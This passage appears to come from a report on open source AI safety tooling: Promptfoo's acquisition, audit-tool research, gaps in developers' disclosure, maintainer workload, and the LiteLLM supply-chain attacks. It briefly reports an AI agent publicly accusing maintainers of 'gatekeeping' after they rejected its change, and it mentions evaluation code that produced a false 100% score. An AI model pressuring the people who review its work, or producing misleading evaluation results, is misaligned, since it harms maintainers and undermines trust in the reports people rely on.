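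Whether a safety tool gets forked depends on who would lose money without a fork. METR could maintain an old version of Inspect, but Kyodo could hardly do the same for Coop. OpenTofu shows that people can learn unfamiliar code when their employers have enough reason to pay them. A test for dangerous knowledge about weapons may be very valuable to the public but earn no company any revenue, so its users can't count on companies to pay for a fork.

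### When a company buys the tool

An acquisition can transfer control without changing the licence, the name or the code. Red Hat's purchase of Chatterbox Labs brought Stuart Battersby to asago. The public record doesn't make clear whether any of Chatterbox's software has also gone into asago, what licence covers the rest, or who maintains it. There also seems to be no count of outside contributions before or after the sale. The purchase shows that a buyer can put a safety company's expertise into shared work, but not yet what happens to users of the original product.

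Promptfoo is a better test because it was already open source and had many users. Developers use the program to attack their own AI applications and see what goes wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, once the deal was final. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo confirmed that they had agreed to the sale and wrote that 130,000 developers used the program each month. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the price was undisclosed. Neither company appears to have announced that the sale has closed.

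The founders promised that Promptfoo "will remain open source". According to Sacra, a company-research site, the command-line program has an MIT licence, and Promptfoo sells a larger platform on top of it. OpenAI could therefore keep the program open source, as promised, while adding new tests only to the paid product or to Frontier. Such a promise is also weaker than a licence. Redis wrote in 2018 that its main project would always keep its existing licence, but changed the licence in 2024.

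However, a sale to a large company may make a more restrictive licence less likely. Promptfoo's founders had to earn a living from the program, whereas OpenAI earns its money elsewhere and has little need to charge for it. The greater danger is a conflict of interest, because Promptfoo tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others, and its founders are joining OpenAI. If an outsider submitted an attack that worked especially well against OpenAI's latest model, an OpenAI employee might decide when to accept it.

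No one has published a study of who has contributed to Promptfoo since March, or of whether the same people still accept changes. Anthropic and Google are in roughly the position that chip makers were in when Meta controlled PyTorch, because their models need to work with a tool that a competitor controls. If the theory holds, the PyTorch result suggests that their engineers should contribute less to Promptfoo after the sale, while ordinary users contribute as much as before.

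A researcher could compare how long outsiders waited for an answer on Promptfoo before and after March 2026, separating changes that concern OpenAI's models from changes that concern competitors' models. Inspect, which kept the same host throughout, could serve as the comparison, as TensorFlow did in the PyTorch study. If the wait for changes concerning competitors' models grew from three days to ten on Promptfoo but stayed the same on Inspect, users would have a reason to suspect the new owner, even though the licence had not changed.

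## What auditors and maintainers report

Auditors and maintainers have described from experience whether tools have helped anyone hold an AI company to account and how long maintainers can keep working on them. Counts of code changes can't show either. The auditors' accounts come mostly from interviews, and the maintainers' from public statements and incident reports.

### 390 tools for seven stages of an audit

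In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit tool as anything an auditor uses, from software to a checklist. They collected 390 tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools.

The researchers began in August 2022 with 148 tools from academic audits, news stories, government reports, legal files and existing lists. They sorted these into groups, then searched Google and GitHub in English for more examples in the groups that had few, until they found no new kinds of tool. They had added 181 tools by October 2022 and added another 61 by September 2023. About 84% of the tools were therefore collected before ChatGPT was released, and all of them before Inspect was.

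The researchers started by interviewing auditors they knew and sometimes followed up referrals. The 35 interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were in North America and five in Europe. Interviews like these are good for discovering problems, but they don't reliably show how common those problems are, because people in the same professional circle may share the same complaints. Two of the researchers were affiliated with the Mozilla Foundation, which promotes open source software.

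The researchers sorted the tools by the stage of an audit they serve:

| Stage | Tools | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | Finding systems and harms worth investigating | AI Incident Database |
| Setting standards | 184 | Deciding what to test for | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Access from the owner | 12 | Studying a model or its data through a channel the owner controls | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
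| Collecting data | 42 | Gathering evidence without relying on the owner | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Measuring or explaining a model's behaviour | Fairlearn |
| Communicating results | 2 | Presenting findings to a wider audience | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | 13 | Pressing for change | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The study also contains a second set of counts, which are slightly higher for most stages but show the same pattern. Each set adds up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve several stages.

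Even the stages with many tools have weaknesses. Of the 184 tools for setting standards, 75 are statements of principle, and some auditors found these too vague to help them decide what to test. The tools for analysing performance concentrate on a few definitions of fairness and on methods of explaining a model's decisions, and some interviewees doubted that those methods were valid. About 78% of all the tools were free and open source, so a lack of open code wasn't the main difficulty.

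Auditors often wrote their own tools, some because the existing ones couldn't handle data on millions of users. An auditor inside one organisation gave a different reason. Because the auditor's team had built the testing system, colleagues who disliked a result couldn't take the question to someone else. "So we have that lever," the auditor said. A shared tool might remove that lever, because a manager could ask another team to rerun the test with more lenient settings. Some of the duplicated work that supporters of shared tools want to eliminate may therefore give auditors authority.

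### Access, independence and the power to act

Suppose a tenants' group believes that a program for screening rental applications rejects too many people with foreign names. With an open source fairness tool, the group could compare the rejection rates in minutes, but it needs three things that software doesn't supply. It first needs the program's decisions, which the vendor holds. It also needs an auditor whom the vendor can't silence, and a court, regulator or large customer that can make the vendor change the program.

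Getting access was among the problems auditors mentioned most often. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one told Ojewale and colleagues. The same auditor said that companies usually give access to people willing to praise the technology. Others complained that Reddit and Twitter had started charging heavily for data, and that platforms made researchers reveal in advance what they were looking for.

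Companies built three-quarters of the tools that give auditors controlled access, and only a quarter of those tools are open source. Companies built only 19% of the tools for collecting evidence independently, and about 74% of those are open source. Open source is therefore most useful to auditors who have to work around a company, but their position is fragile because a software licence doesn't guarantee access to the company's data. One journalist said that programs for collecting data from websites "break all the time". In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind Ad Observer, a tool that let volunteers donate data for a study of the company's advertising. Facebook first suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, and backed down when the commission called the statement inaccurate.

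The same journalist still preferred to work from outside, because a company can limit what an invited auditor sees and because a system affects people through its outputs. Auditing from outside works for a search engine or chatbot that anyone can query, but much less well for tenant screening, where each applicant sees at most one decision.

Auditors who get access can still lose their independence. Interviewees described organisations that blocked publication of an audit or narrowed its scope. Employees risk their jobs, and outsiders risk legal action under anti-hacking laws if they break a website's terms of use. Open code lets a second team repeat a disputed analysis if it can also get the data.

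Audits can lead to changes without a regulator. Early audits of facial recognition and of software that predicts reoffending led to campaigns, and sometimes to changes in the systems. But publicity works best against companies that care about their reputation, and Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry where people could look up audit reports. They also cite an earlier survey of AI auditors in which more than 65% said the audited organisation hadn't committed to fixing problems by a set date. Even AISI, which has far better access than most auditors, can't order a company to fix the problems it finds.

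### What developers leave out

The EvalEval coalition, one of asago's partners, has since compared what developers and outsiders publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

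Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. It got 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside studies on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, plus public leaderboards. A paper found by searching for bias tests will nearly always describe one in detail, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure how much a report reveals, so a detailed report of a bad test can still score well.

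Outsiders can't fill some of the gaps in developers' reporting. They can test a model for bias or harmful content if they can use it, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from or what the people labelling it were paid. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered the labellers' working conditions, and outside studies almost never did.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the reports fit the second account, because detail on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also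 declined over the years, but its average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied.

An organisation that favours open models doesn't necessarily publish more about them. In a sample of 16 developers, Google had the highest average score, 1.30, while EleutherAI scored 0.61 and Hugging Face 0.43. Several of the researchers work for EleutherAI or Hugging Face, so the low scores make favouritism towards their employers unlikely.

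Reuel and colleagues left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these mostly concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, not social harms. Their results therefore update the 2024 findings on social harms but can't show whether developers disclose equally little about dangerous capabilities.

Discovering harms, one of the stages with few tools in 2024, still depends on people who know the setting. Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026) records a panel discussion in which Mala Kumar of the non-profit Humane Intelligence described a healthcare organisation in Nigeria that wanted a benchmark but couldn't say whether it was worried about invented facts in Yoruba, bias in Hausa or something else. Another speaker, Tarunima Prabhakar, described an organisation supporting people with HIV that wanted its chatbot to discuss sexual health with adolescents. A standard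 guardrail would probably block those conversations, and a standard safety test might count the right answer as a failure. Humane Intelligence planned to release its red-teaming software as open source later in 2026, which would help such organisations record what their experts find, although they would still have to recruit those experts.

### Maintenance and AI-generated contributions

Auditors who build a tool usually have to maintain it too. Those who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues wanted longer grants, and one suggested giving tools expiry dates. Expiry dates make sense for safety tests, because an outdated test can keep producing reassuring scores. The researchers also suggest working with hosts such as the Linux Foundation, which already hosted several of the tools, though a host doesn't necessarily supply maintainers.

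AI has made it much easier to send maintainers more work. Sanket Verma is on the board of NumFOCUS, a non-profit that supports scientific software projects such as NumPy. On the same panel, Verma described a contributor who used ChatGPT to write a 13,000-line change to OCaml, a programming language, and submitted it without understanding what it did or might break. A careful reviewer checking 200 lines an hour would need 65 hours to review it.

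In another case, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. When the maintainers rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing them of "gatekeeping", and later apologised. Maintainers who turn down a poor contribution may now also have to deal with a public complaint, which an agent can write with almost no effort.

Verma presumably chose these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how much of a typical week a maintainer spends on AI-generated code. Digital Watch reports similar trouble at other projects, but gives no figures. AI-written code is also improving quickly. Better code would waste less of a reviewer's time, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. In an evaluation framework, a few plausible lines of code that exclude unreadable answers from the score could produce a false 100%, as happened with Gemma-4.

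A project could require a named person to explain every change and answer questions about it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. This rule would have stopped the OCaml submission without banning useful AI assistance. Verma also thinks AI could help newcomers navigate a large codebase, which might eventually give projects more maintainers.

### A malicious release of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open source program that gives an organisation one point of access to models from many companies. It also handles budgets, logs and guardrails. A single company develops it, so it is not vendor-neutral. An installation may hold the access keys to all of an organisation's AI services, so any fault in it is serious. On 18 March 2026, for example, the company reported that some custom guardrails could cause users' secret keys to appear in LiteLLM's logs.

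Six days later, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. They uploaded them to PyPI, the public service from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's incident report (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI blocked the versions, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because PyPI runs the service and the longer time reflects worse on its own response.

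The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may install a program hundreds of times a day. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

An outsider, Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch, discovered the attack, which partly supports the argument that many people will look for faults in open software. However, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a mistake in the malicious code overloaded a computer, which revealed the attack. Without that mistake, the theft might have gone on for much longer. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and acted on it 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

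Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the versions by 16:00 UTC that day, less than five and a half hours after the first upload. LiteLLM paused new releases, published a list of versions it had checked, and shared outside contributors' scripts for finding affected systems. It also hired outside auditors and began paying people who reported serious flaws.

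PyPI, which gains 700 to 800 new projects every day, relied heavily on two security specialists, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, for its response. They worked with LiteLLM and with a second project attacked in the same campaign. Alpha-Omega, a funding programme for open source security, supports both specialists' jobs, so thousands of companies benefit from their work, and most probably pay nothing for it.

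### What limited the damage

People who use the same tool may not all be exposed to its faults at the same time. Programmers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions accounted for about 780 installations a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. Most of the others had specified an older one. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package had too, and its users were unaffected. Specifying an older version gave users some of the protection that a second tool would have offered, without anyone having to build one.

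PyPI recommends going further and setting computers to ignore new releases for a few days. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions, but it would also delay real fixes, so PyPI advises exempting security updates. Someone also has to examine new releases during the wait, and PyPI relies on security researchers to scan them. Without the computer crash that exposed this attack, those researchers might have taken longer to notice it.

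The central repair was fast, but it couldn't recover what the attackers had stolen. Deleting a malicious version protects everyone who hasn't installed it. Organisations that have installed it must each replace every password and key the program could reach, and some may not know they were affected. The argument that one repair protects all users therefore works better for an ordinary bug than for a theft.

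A second attack, on 21 October, tested the improvements LiteLLM had made since March. LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, it stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time it also reached the ready-to-run packages, which remained affected for about another hour. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, an attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

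LiteLLM traced the October attack to a secret key in a file it had accidentally published in May. Staff had removed the file but hadn't cancelled the key. Reading LiteLLM's public code wouldn't have revealed that mistake, which lay in how the company handled its secrets. Outside inspection was more useful after the attack, when several security companies analysed the malicious code and published their findings. LiteLLM explained the cause within two days and left its earlier, partly mistaken statements online with a note that they were wrong.

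The two attacks show that a popular open source project can fail badly twice in seven months, even after outside auditors have examined it. They can't show whether such projects fail more often than closed ones, and nobody has compared similar open and closed products over the same period. A closed vendor could lose a key in the same way and disclose less about it. It is also unclear whether a foundation would have prevented either attack. It might have paid for stricter checks on releases, but it might also have increased the risk of losing a key by giving keys to more people.

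### Repairs that help attackers

AI is also making it riskier to publish a security fix, because anyone can ask a model to compare the old and new code and identify the flaw. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when it releases a fix, rather than when it later publishes a description of the flaw. It has therefore started giving fixes for the most severe flaws to its enterprise customers first.

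LiteLLM tried this with a flaw that affected only those customers. It finished the fix on 6 October and published it on 27 October, a week later than planned, because it had trouble reaching every customer and confirming that they had updated. Staff had to build, test and publish every release twice. For three weeks, release engineers spent most of their time adapting fixes to older versions, a workload that LiteLLM called unsustainable.

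Users of the free version were not harmed in that trial, but they could be in future. Trail of Bits, a security firm, has since reviewed LiteLLM in a programme it runs with OpenAI and found more flaws. LiteLLM says repairs for the most severe ones will also go to the private channel first. If one of these flaws affects the free version, its users will be running software the company knows to be unsafe until the public release. This may still be safer for them than learning of the flaw on the same day as attackers, provided nobody else finds it and no customer leaks the repair.

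LiteLLM says it is considering how to include free users. A foundation with many members would face the same choice, but it could prioritize early repairs by how much harm a failure would cause. A hospital without a contract would then come before a paying customer with less at stake.
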